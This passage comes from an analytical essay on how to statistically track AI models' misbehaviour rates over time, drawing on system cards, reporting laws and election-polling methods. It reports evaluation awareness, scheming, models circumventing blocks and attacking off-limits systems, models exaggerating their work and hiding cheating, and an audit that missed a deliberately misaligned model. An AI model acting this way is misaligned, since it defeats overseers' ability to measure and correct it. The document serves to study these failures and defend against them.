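New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). It doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to the reference list of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). It creates no duty unless it becomes law.

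The European Union's rules come closest to producing a regular series of readings. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits its signatories to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, listing what has changed in the report and why. The code is one optional way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers under the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The public gets only summaries of the reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

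None of these reporting duties requires developers to repeat the same test and publish the count. Delaney and colleagues note that developers have considerable discretion over what they include in reports on internal use, especially under the two state laws. A company could meet every deadline and still use a different cheating test each time. The rules therefore reduce the risk of complete silence more than the risk of selective reporting. Regulators would learn much more from these rules if they named a few tests to repeat and required developers to report the number of runs, including unpublished ones. This would add costs for developers, and the list would need regular revision because it could otherwise keep weak tests in use for too long.

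The exceptions in the EU code also create different kinds of gaps. A signatory can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, and a tracker could then reasonably carry the last estimate forward. It can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, which delays the evidence. A third exception covers models that count as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified. Because these reports are missing for models assessed as safe, an average of the remaining reports could make the industry look more dangerous than it is. The AI Office could prevent some of these errors by publishing which exception each company used.

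## Testing whether there is a stable state to track

Even if developers published every result, tracking would still depend on the assumption that the readings reflect a state that exists and stays stable long enough to estimate. This assumption combines five claims: the state lasts from one reading to the next, it is the same in tests as in ordinary use, the test keeps measuring the same thing, testing doesn't distort what it measures, and a model has a tendency to misbehave that exists independently of the situation. Each claim needs its own check because any of them can fail while the others hold.

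### When models change between readings

When developer A releases a new model, the cheating rate measured on its old model describes a model that many people no longer use. A trend model can account for this by letting the rate jump at each release, but we still need a reason to treat A's successive models as one series. A simple test is whether the cheating rate of a developer's old model predicts that of its new model better than the rates of other developers' models do.

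Ford and colleagues' results for four developers pass this test. The developers ranked in the same order on their earlier and later models, and the log-odds of a successful attack correlated at 0.98 between the two generations. Four developers is a very small sample, but the result suggests that something about a company persists, perhaps its training methods.

Other indicators fail the stability test. Sol's record on OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within an authorised target gave no reason to expect that Astra would score 0%. For an indicator like this, a tracker should start a new series at each release and use the developer's record only as a weak prior.

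Models can also change under the same name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its scores for older models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch. If a tracker took the first score for Sol, an older model, from Sol's own system card and the second from Astra's, the difference could reflect a change of version or test. Repeating the same test often, or comparing a model's detailed answers with stored ones, can reveal a change of version.

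Naik (2026), in *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, describes a series of this kind. The title page calls it a nine-week study, but its nine runs took place within six weeks, from 10 April to 22 May. In each run, every model faced 400 adversarial prompts drawn from a fixed collection. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the four models that took part every time:

| Run | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o Mini | Average |
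|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | 6.0% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| 12 April | 7.5% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| 14 April | 4.3% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| 17 April | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| 24 April | 6.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| 2 May | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| 8 May | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 16 May | 7.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
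| 22 May | 6.8% | 5.3% | 6.0% | 9.3% | 6.8% |

All four models improved sharply on 14 April and got worse again by 24 April. Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models in the same direction on the same days, so the test probably caused the swings. Naik drew a new sample of prompts for each run, and some samples probably contained prompts that were easier to refuse. Someone who followed only Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate fell from 7.0% to 2.8% in two days, might have suspected a hidden update.

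A tracker can separate the two kinds of change by splitting each reading into three parts:

reading = model's level + run effect + remaining error

The run effect is whatever raises or lowers all the models' results together. If the models' errors were independent, the average in the last column would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, but it has one of 1.5, so the run effect is real. Once we subtract it, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which is no more than sampling alone would produce. Between the first four runs and the last five, no model moved more than about 0.6 points (roughly one standard error) relative to the other three. We would probably have detected a lasting change of 1.5 points in one model, but not a change of half a point.

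The run effect doesn't explain everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined on 14 April, fell from 8.0% to 7.3% between 17 and 24 April, while the average for the other four rose by more than three points. This could be chance, but it is the only place in the data where it would be worth checking whether the model had changed.

The same study also shows how easily a few failures in a small sample can look like a major change. Naik measured how quickly safeguards weakened over ten-turn conversations and calls the last run a "watershed" because four of the seven models scored at least 1.11 points per turn. These conversations used only 5% of the attacks, or 20 per model. One extra failure among 20 attacks adds 5 percentage points, or 0.56 points per turn when divided over the nine steps between turns. The published scores of 0.56, 1.11 and 1.67 are therefore consistent with one, two and three extra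 failures.

Comparing models with each other can't reveal a change they all share. If every developer strengthened its safeguards in the same week, the formula above would count the improvement as a run effect. An evaluator can solve this by including a control, an open model with weights stored on the evaluator's own computers. The control can't change, so any movement in its score beyond chance must come from the test.

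### Behaviour in tests and in use

A tracker that estimates cheating from tests is useful mainly if the model behaves similarly when people use it. This may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model might then behave better than usual, or it might behave worse, for instance because it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

Developers look for awareness in two ways. They can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, or they can examine the patterns of activity inside the model for signs that it represents its situation as a test. The rates below are Anthropic's. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite the first four, and *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of a system card, gives the last:

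| What Anthropic measured | Rate |
|---|---|
| Written signs of awareness, Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment test | about 9% |
| Internal signs, problems from a coding benchmark | about 26% |
| Internal signs, a test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal signs, real conversations whose users had agreed to share them | under 1% |
| Internal signs, Claude Mythos Preview, main behavioural tests | about 29% |

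The most important result is that awareness of being tested is common in the tests and rare in real conversations. Written signs alone would miss much of this awareness. Astra wrote much more often than Sol about being tested, and Transformer points out that Astra's true rate of awareness may be higher still, because it puts less of its thinking into words. Transformer also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this awareness made its tests much less useful.

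Models' awareness of being tested is itself hard to track. Mythos Preview made about 30% more written comments about being tested than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributes this mainly to more refusals and a different way of phrasing them, according to *Evaluation Awareness*. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own measure showed a rise in written awareness, while data from Petri, its open-source auditing tool, showed the opposite, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

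High awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and Anthropic's evidence so far points to small effects. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model can largely tell tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Researchers also weakened the internal signs of awareness in Opus 4.6 and repeated an audit. Anthropic says, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator. This may understate the effect of awareness, because the intervention reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced the model's internal representation of being tested.

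Even a modest effect of test awareness can create a false trend if later models suspect tests more often. Suppose developer A's models cheat on 14% of tasks when they don't suspect a test and on 2% when they do. If the first model suspects a test in one run out of six, evaluator X measures a cheating rate of 12%, which is A's first reading. If a later model suspects a test in three runs out of four, X measures 5%, which is A's last reading. Yet both models cheat at the same rate when they are equally suspicious, and users, whose requests seldom look like tests, would see a rate of about 14% throughout.

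Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the gap directly. The evaluator gives the model the same task in two conditions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and scores both by the same rule. The evaluation differential is then:

evaluation differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in use-like conditions

An evaluator that pools the two conditions can't recover this gap, no matter how many runs it adds. Suppose one model never cheats in tests and always cheats in use, while another cheats half the time in both. If half the runs come from each condition, both models have an overall rate of 50%, but the differential is −100 points for the first and zero for the second.

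The paper also gives an example of a safety conclusion reversing. A model schemes (pursues a hidden aim by deceiving people) in 5% of test runs, and the highest acceptable rate in use is 10%, so the model seems to pass. If the differential is −20 points, the rate in use is 25% and the model fails. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI and Apollo Research found the same pattern in a real experiment. Training against scheming reduced covert behaviour in tests and made the model more aware of being tested. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about the test and decreased when they introduced such reasoning, so awareness caused at least part of the measured improvement. We can't tell how large the remaining improvement is in use, because a test without that awareness still differs from ordinary use.

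For developer A, evaluator X could rerun the 100 tasks behind the last reading in a use-like setting. Suppose A's model cheated on 5 tasks in the original test-like setting and cheats on 14 in the use-like one. It cheats on 3 tasks in both settings, 2 only in the test-like setting and 11 only in the use-like setting. If the setting made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time. The differential is −9 points, with a 95% interval from about −16 to −2. Using the same tasks in both settings makes the comparison more precise, because each task's difficulty affects both counts.

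The hard part is making the use-like condition convincing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) partly achieved this in *Investigating models for misalignment*. It built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and ran tasks there that were summarised from its own staff's real use of Claude. Models couldn't reliably tell the results from records of the original work. But when AISI asked them to pick out alignment tests, such as requests that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, they could still do so, because the task itself revealed that it was a test. The paired method therefore works best for everyday behaviour such as cheating on code, and worst for rare and alarming behaviour, where an undetected gap would do the most harm.

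If the two conditions give different rates, the tracker should keep a separate state for each and estimate the gap between them for every new model. If nobody can build a test condition that credibly resembles ordinary use, the tracker should label its estimate as a rate in tests. In either case, a model that broke into a server during a test is capable of doing so, even if it suspected it was being tested. A test that pushes a model harder towards misbehaviour than ordinary use does can also give an upper limit on the rate in ordinary use, though the evaluator has to check that the pressure does increase misbehaviour.

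### When a test changes its meaning

Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same thing in the same way across models and dates. Two equally safe models should have the same expected score, even if they came out two years apart, but using identical questions doesn't guarantee this.

Saturation is the simplest way for a test to lose its meaning. OpenAI dropped two of its older tests of prompt injection (attacks hidden in material a model reads) because recent models score close to the maximum. On another prompt injection test, Astra resists 99.99% of attacks. When all the scores are that high, the differences between them may come from mislabelled questions.

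Replacing the questions creates a different problem if the new ones come from the old model's failures. Suppose two models each fail 10% of 1,000 prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If testers keep only the 100 prompts that the older model failed, the older model fails all of them and the newer one fails about 10%, although the two are equally safe. Several of OpenAI's comparisons have a milder version of this bias. For example, attacking models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and Sol should therefore be expected to score lower, so the difference between Sol and Astra probably overstates the improvement. Testers could make the comparison fairer by putting the same effort into writing attacks against each model and then using all the attacks on both.

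Psychologists use a more general check, comparing people who have the same overall score but belong to different groups and looking for questions that one group finds much easier. A tracker can do the same with older and newer models. If newer models pass a particular task far more often than older models with the same overall score, the task may have leaked into their training data. The tracker should drop such tasks and use the ones that don't show this gap to link the old and new scores. If too few remain, it should start a new series.

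The relationships between tests can also change. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected the scores of 39 language models on 14 capability benchmarks. He measured how much of the variation on four of them a single common factor could explain, in four successive periods:

| Period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
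| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the second period, models that did well on one benchmark did well on all of them, so one number summarised a model well. In the last period, which began with models that reason at length before answering, scores on different benchmarks seem to have become less closely related. If so, an index built in 2023 would have kept producing scores after they had stopped describing the models well.

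The evidence for the split is thin, as Krakauer stresses. With only four models and four benchmarks, the strongest factor in unrelated scores would explain about 60% of the variation on average, so we can infer very little from the 64%. The 92% from eight models is much more informative. A tracker should still use the method, re-estimating the correlations between its indicators at regular intervals with enough models each time, and stop publishing a combined score if the correlations weaken.

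A strong common factor can also be misleading. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that standard factor models of benchmark scores often measure the size of the language model. Larger models do better at almost everything, so size alone can make unrelated abilities look like one. Kearns built a factor model that includes size as a variable that can influence several separate abilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new factor model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

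A safety tracker could make the same mistake with capability. If more capable models are better at understanding harmful requests and following complicated rules, several safety scores will rise together as capability grows. Calling their common factor "safety" would then credit a developer with improving safety when it had only built a more capable model. The remedy is to include a capability score in the statistical model and check what the safety scores still have in common.

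### Rising incident counts and stricter monitoring

Counts of real incidents avoid the artificial setting of a test, but their meaning depends on how hard people look for incidents. Political scientists have long struggled with this problem in measuring human rights. Christopher Fariss's *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) starts from scores that researchers derive from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. These scores showed little improvement over time. Fariss argued that the monitors had become stricter, because they had more information, looked in more places and treated as abuse some acts that earlier reports had passed over.

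His model gives each country a hidden level of respect for human rights that changes from year to year, much like the state in Jackman's model. A form of item response theory links that level to the scores. In the earlier notation, the chance of a good score depends on a(θ − b), where θ is the country's real record and b is how demanding the standard is. If θ and b both rise by one, that chance stays the same, so the reports alone can't show whether the record stagnated or improved under a stricter standard.

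Fariss separated them with a second kind of evidence, records of mass killings and other extreme events. He let b change each year for the scores based on annual reports but held it constant for the extreme events, reasoning that researchers keep correcting those records as new evidence appears. The estimates then showed an improvement that the reports had hidden. If researchers also changed what they counted as a mass killing, b would not be constant for those records and the estimated improvement would be wrong.

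The number of AI incidents in a year is roughly:

reported incidents = number of uses × true rate × share detected

Suppose agents cause 1,000 serious incidents in one year and monitors detect 20% of them, so the public hears of 200. A year later, usage is the same, but agents cause 600 serious incidents and monitors detect 60% of them. The public now hears of 360, so reports have risen by 80% even though incidents have fallen by 40%.

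This could easily happen soon. With Astra's release, OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use in which the model has tools. Better monitoring should produce more reports from OpenAI over the following months, even if Astra behaves better than Sol. Worse behaviour would also produce more reports, so a higher count shouldn't reassure anyone by itself.

A developer can find out which explanation is right by running its new monitor on stored records from before the change. It can also plant violations and measure what share the monitor catches. Outsiders, who usually can't do either, can follow Fariss and look for incidents that would come to light under almost any standard. Break-ins that the victim discovers are a reasonable choice, because their detection doesn't depend on the developer's monitoring. But they are rare, and victims may get better at noticing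 them. If none of these checks is possible, a tracker should let the share detected vary over time in its model and accept wider intervals.

### Training against the measurement

Safety tests can lead to changes in the AI models being tested, because developers run them partly to find out what to fix. Most statistical models assume this doesn't happen. Once developers train an AI model to do better on a test, its score on that test is no longer an independent measure of the training's result.

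In Petri, an AI auditor places the model under test in a long scenario, such as running a shop on the dark web or facing shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. A second AI model then judges the transcript. In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, published a chart of the resulting misalignment scores in *Alignment is not solved*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, from May. Opus 4.5, from November, scored better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 matched Opus 4.5.

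*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes Leike as welcoming "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", a score that developers can improve by repeatedly adjusting their models. Rinehart considers this a great advantage because it turns alignment into something like an engineering target. It is also a reason for caution when tracking safety over time, because a score is less trustworthy as evidence when people are working to improve it.

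Leike has good reasons to think the fall in misalignment is real. Fixed tests, anecdotes and users' impressions all pointed to it. Anthropic also checked whether the models' awareness of being tested explained the result. While developing Opus 4.5, it found and removed training data that was making the model more aware of tests. If awareness had been producing the good scores, removing the data should have made them worse, but the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. Leike concludes that awareness had some effect, but a minor one compared with the progress. He makes this claim only about Anthropic's models.

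Later results don't fall steadily. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the best result yet on its automated audit. A company that could fully control the score would be unlikely to release a model that scored worse than its predecessor, so the worse result is modest evidence that the score still measures something.

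The main objection is that developers can remove only the misbehaviour they can see. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of difficult situations and the auditor detects half of these cases, so the reported rate is 10%. The developer then trains away nine tenths of the cases the auditor can detect and none of the others. The reported rate falls from 10% to 1%, a 90% reduction, while the true rate falls from 20% to 11%, a 45% reduction. Almost all the remaining misbehaviour is the kind the auditor misses. The gap between the two reductions would be smaller if the training also reduced the hidden cases.

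*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become more aligned on several measures, but it lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the problems that remain unsolved. Its author sees little sign so far of models scheming or colluding, which is why one model can still monitor another. He warns that if this changed, even measuring alignment would become hard.

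The strongest evidence of hidden misbehaviour comes from using the models. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that when he used Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, they often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making it clear. Their behaviour was far worse than he would have expected from Anthropic's system cards. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* retells a case in which a model built a research dataset whose questions already contained their answers. The model showed Greenblatt neat examples without mentioning the flaw, but identified it as soon as he asked whether it noticed any issues.

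Greenblatt's report is relevant to Petri, which also relies on an AI judge. When he asked AI models to review other models' work, they missed cheating much more often if he didn't tell them to look for it, and sometimes missed it even if he did. A write-up that convinces a reviewer could also convince Petri's judge.

But his account is one expert's experience and gives no rates. He says his tasks are unusual and probably make these problems more common, and that this explains part of the gap between the cards and his experience. He attributes another part to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own metrics and internal use. He also found Opus 4.6 significantly better than Opus 4.5 at finishing its work, which agrees with the direction of Leike's chart. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic has greatly reduced the dramatic misbehaviour that Petri's scenarios provoke, but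 has made less progress on quiet dishonesty in work that is hard to check. This seems the most likely reading, and it would mean that the fall in Petri scores is a poor guide to progress on quiet dishonesty.

A tracker can test for this by comparing developers' scores on a test they optimise for with their scores on one they have never seen. If both improve equally, the training has probably changed the model's general behaviour, but if only the familiar score improves, the developer has mostly trained for the test. OpenAI did something close to this for Astra, using two tests that it wrote only after training. When a second AI model blocked an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the block came from the environment, such as an error message denying access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These improvements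 are large, but OpenAI wrote both the tests and the training data, and may have had the same kinds of misbehaviour in mind for each.

Another check is to plant a model known to be misaligned and see whether the auditor notices. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that Anthropic tried this with a deliberately misaligned version of Mythos Preview, and its internal audit failed to detect it. A good audit result therefore can't rule out serious misalignment, though one failure isn't enough to tell how often the audit would miss a model that became misaligned by accident.

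A score that fails these tests is still worth keeping, because it records progress on the problems that developers can see. The tracker should let the relationship between the score and the underlying state weaken over time, and rely more on secret tests and evidence from use. Secret tests also become less useful, because every published result gives developers some idea of what to fix. An evaluator therefore needs a supply of new tasks and should retire the old ones on a schedule.

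### A profile of rates instead of one tendency

A model's cheating rate may not depend on the model alone, even if the model is fixed, the tests are perfect and the model doesn't know it is being tested. A model that respects one kind of limit may ignore another. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat behaviour as a function of the model, the software around it and the context. They cite a study by AISI in which models' sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question.

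Sol's results in the Astra system card vary even more (the first three rows are for maximum reasoning effort):

| Situation | What counted as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model blocks an action | Trying to get around the decision | 5% | 0% |
| An error or warning blocks the way | Looking for another route | 64% | 19% |
| An extremely hard hacking task | Attacking an off-limits part of the test system | 55.4% | 0% |
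| A message board with improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks without rules on asking for approval | Any of several harmful outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office tasks with those rules | Any of several harmful outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Any overall failure rate for Sol depends on how we weight the rows. If the first three situations were equally common, Sol would fail in about 41% of cases. If 90% of cases were like the first and the other two shared the rest, it would fail in about 10%. OpenAI chose many of these situations because they were likely to cause trouble, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

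Models may still have general tendencies. Astra did better than Sol in every row, which would be a strange coincidence if the situations had nothing in common. But the size of the improvement varies. Without the approval rules, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% for Sol to 6.8% for Astra, or by 2.1 in log-odds. With the rules, which are the default for users, they fell from 7.4% to 4.3%, or by only 0.6. A tracker that used the figures without the rules would greatly overstate the improvement for most users.

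The order of models can also change. GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same family as Sol, had slightly more harmful outcomes than Sol without the approval rules (19.7% against 18.8%) and slightly fewer with them (7.2% against 8.0%), though these gaps are small enough to be chance. Mythos Preview is a more worrying case. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that it behaved better than its predecessors in most areas. But when researchers started it on misleading work in alignment research, it continued in 7% of cases, compared with 3–4% for earlier models. An average over all areas would have hidden this increase.

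To test whether one tendency is enough, a tracker can add two terms to its model:

log-odds of misbehaviour = developer's level + effect of the situation + developer–situation interaction

The situation effect captures how much more often models in general behave unsafely in some situations than in others. The interaction captures whether particular models do unusually well or badly in particular situations. If the interaction is small, the situations differ only in difficulty, and the developer's level is a fair summary. If it is large, a developer that looks safe in one situation may not be safe in another, so the tracker should publish a separate rate and trend for each situation.

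A profile needs more data. If evaluator X splits its 100 tasks equally among five situations, each rate comes from only 20 tasks, and even an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of 14%. Partial pooling across situations helps, as it does across developers, but it also pulls an unusual rate towards the others. X would do better to choose a few situations in advance, including a common one and one where failure would be especially harmful, and test each thoroughly. It can still publish a single figure by weighting the rates according to how often each situation arises in a particular kind of use. A company whose office agents follow approval rules and a laboratory that runs hacking tests should then get different figures for the same model.

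## Checking the tracker and acting on its estimates

A tracker can produce a rate and an interval for every situation and still be badly wrong. Before anyone acts on its estimates, the analyst should run four checks: recover a known path from simulated data, compare simulated readings with real ones, predict readings withheld from the tracker, and count how often its intervals contain the result.

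### Recovering a known path

For the first check, the analyst invents a true path for a developer's cheating rate, simulates readings with the same dates, evaluators and numbers of tasks as the real ones, and fits the tracker to them. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building statistical models, describes this as arguably the only point where we can directly check estimates of a hidden quantity, because we know the right answer only in a simulation. The check catches coding errors and shows when the readings are too sparse to inform the tracker's estimates.

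The simulated data don't have to follow the tracker's own assumptions. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026) suggests simulating from one model and fitting another. Suppose developer A's true cheating rate was 12% until a release in month 12 cut it to 3%, and every test gave exactly its expected result. The Kalman filter with a monthly variance of 0.01 would estimate 6.9% in month 17, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 11.5%, which excludes the true 3%. If the release had instead raised the rate from 3% to 12%, the filter would estimate 9.4%, with an interval of 6.3% to 13.8%, which includes the true 12%. Tests that find few cheats get little weight, so the filter's estimate responds more slowly to an improvement than to a deterioration. That may be acceptable in a safety tracker, but its users should know about it.

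A single simulation can be misleading, since even a correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty. In simulation-based calibration, the analyst draws a true path from the prior, simulates readings, fits the tracker, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. About 950 of the 95% intervals should contain the true value. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes a more detailed version, in which the analyst records where the true value falls within each posterior. If the tracker is well calibrated, the true value is equally likely to fall at any position.

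Software that ignored every reading and always returned the prior would pass this procedure, because the true values come from that same prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by also checking quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood. Good average results can also hide errors for particular kinds of data, so *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) distinguishes global checks from local ones that examine the data actually observed.

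The simulations may also reveal an absurd prior. *Bayesian Workflow* mentions a prior that produced simulated air pollution denser than a black hole. With a monthly variance of 0.1, the tracker's prior for a developer now at 7% would allow anything from 0.06% to 90% in five years. That wide range is a good reason to prefer a smaller variance.

A tracker that fails on data simulated from its own model is unlikely to work on real data, but passing is much weaker evidence that it will. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) stresses that simulation-based calibration tests only the computation and can't show whether the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

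### Comparing simulated readings with real ones

For the second check, the analyst simulates many sets of readings from the fitted tracker and looks for ways the real set differs from them, such as more zeros or larger jumps. This check would have revealed the run effect in Naik's data, because the models' average rate varied more than twice as much as it would in simulations from a tracker with independent errors.

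The forecasting site Votamatic did something similar before the 2012 US presidential election. Its *Can We Trust the Polls?* (2012) compared state polls with the site's own estimates of opinion. It found 54% of the polls within their 50% margins of error, 93% within their 90% margins and 96% within their 95% margins, almost exactly as random sampling would predict.

But Votamatic measured the polls' errors against its own estimates, so a lean shared by all the pollsters would have left these figures unchanged. As the site acknowledged, nobody could detect such a lean before election day. Even differences between pollsters can be hard to see. If half the polls leaned three points towards Obama and the other half were unbiased, a chart of all the results would still have only one peak. Safety trackers have far fewer readings, so they can miss larger problems.

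### Predicting readings the tracker hasn't seen

For the third check, the analyst removes the latest readings, refits the tracker to the rest and uses it to predict the removed readings. Removing readings at random would make the task too easy, because the tracker could use later readings to predict earlier ones.

From A's first four readings, the filter predicts a rate of 8.2% in month 17 and roughly 2 to 17 cheats in X's 100 tasks. X found 5, which is within that range, but almost any reasonable model would have passed this check. The check becomes useful when the analyst can repeat it across many developers and dates, because it can then show that a trend model reacts too slowly or extends every decline too far.

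The fourth check is to count how often the intervals contain the result, which shows whether the tracker is overconfident. This check also needs many predictions. Out of 20 results, 95% intervals should contain about 19, but intervals that really had only 80% coverage would still contain 18 or more about 21% of the time. Votamatic used 90% intervals for its state forecasts, which left room to detect underconfidence as well as overconfidence. It also announced before the election that it would accept 80% coverage but would revisit its assumptions if coverage was much lower. Whoever runs a safety tracker should also publish the criteria in advance, as Long did before rejecting the model that failed them.

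None of these checks on real readings can confirm that the tracker's estimate of the underlying state is right. The tracker would predict the same readings if A's true rate were higher and both evaluators' house effects were correspondingly lower. It could also predict every future test correctly while the model cheated more often outside tests. The same problem arises with the curves that fit METR's time horizons equally well but give different forecasts.

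### What elections revealed about polling error

Pollsters can eventually check their estimates of the underlying state against an election result. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections in the United States between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the reported margins of error implied.

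| Type of election | How often 95% intervals based on sampling error contained the result | Average size of the bias shared by an election's polls |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President | 88% | 1.2 points |

The shared bias matters most for a tracker because pooling can't remove it. Pollsters share errors because they miss the same hard-to-reach people and make similar guesses about who will vote. AI evaluators that use similar judges also share errors.

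Shirani-Mehr and colleagues first tested their statistical model on synthetic polls that had no bias. The model estimated a bias of about 0.2 points, close enough to zero to make the much larger estimates from real polls believable.

But part of what they counted as error may have been real change. Voters can change their minds between a poll and the election, and the statistical model allowed only for a straight-line drift. In *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2024) replaced the line with a random walk that ends at the election result. They still found bias, but concluded that earlier estimates of it were too extreme by 10% for presidential elections and 25% for Senate elections.

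Doubling a safety tracker's intervals is a useful first test of whether a conclusion depends on narrow intervals, but it doesn't guarantee that they cover the full error. *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) explains that the factor of two doesn't apply to all surveys, and that the error can be many times larger when the sample isn't random. Safety tests are closer to this second case because evaluators choose their tasks instead of drawing them at random from real use.

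### A substitute for election day

Tierney and Volfovsky call the election a "peek" at a hidden process and note that other fields rarely, if ever, get one. For cheating, the closest substitute would be a random audit of real use. A developer could draw 2,000 sessions at random from users who had agreed to it and have several experts examine each far more closely than a monitor can. If they found cheating in 140, the rate would be 7%, with a sampling margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. A yearly audit would give the tracker a measured rate to anchor its estimates. However, only the developer has the sessions, experts can miss well-hidden cheating, and users who agree may differ from those who don't.

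Evaluators could also train a model to cheat on a known share of tasks, then ask several others to estimate that share without being told it. Comparing their estimates with the true share would test for errors that the evaluators have in common, although deliberately trained cheating may be easier to spot than cheating that arises naturally.

Some indicators will probably never have real-world outcomes to test them against. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimates of cyberattack risk can draw on breach reports, but modern records contain almost no sophisticated biological attacks. The paper therefore describes the numbers in a biological risk model as structured expert priors.

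### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a regulator wants to act if a developer's cheating rate exceeds 10%. The filter's final estimate for A is −2.59 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.26. A rate of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, which is 1.5 standard deviations higher, so the probability that A's rate exceeds 10% is about 7%. Changing the assumptions gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Probability that A's rate exceeds 10% |
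|---|---|
| Random walk, monthly variance 0.01, X's scale | 7% |
| Straight-line trend | 1% |
| Monthly variance 0.001 | 15% |
| Total error twice as large | 23% |
| Average house effect set to zero | 47% |
| Y's scale | 92% |

The last two rows matter most, so the regulator's rule has to name an evaluator and a test. Otherwise, A could be rated almost certainly below the limit or almost certainly above it, depending on which ones are used.

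Once the scale is fixed, the regulator still has to decide how high the probability must be. Let M be the cost of missing a real problem and F the cost of a false alarm. If p is the probability that the problem is real, staying silent costs p × M on average and raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × F. The alarm is worth raising when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed problem costs five times as much as a false alarm, the alarm level is 17%, and a probability of 7% doesn't justify action. If it costs twenty times as much, the level is about 5% and the regulator should act. The break-even ratio for A is about 14. (The formula treats every rate above 10% as equally bad. If a rate of 30% would do far more harm than one of 11%, the regulator should weight the cost by the possible rates.)

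Different actions should have different alarm levels. Asking X to repeat a test takes little effort, even if the repeat turns out to be unnecessary, so a probability of 7% may be enough. Stopping a release is disruptive, so it should require a much higher probability unless the possible harm is extreme.

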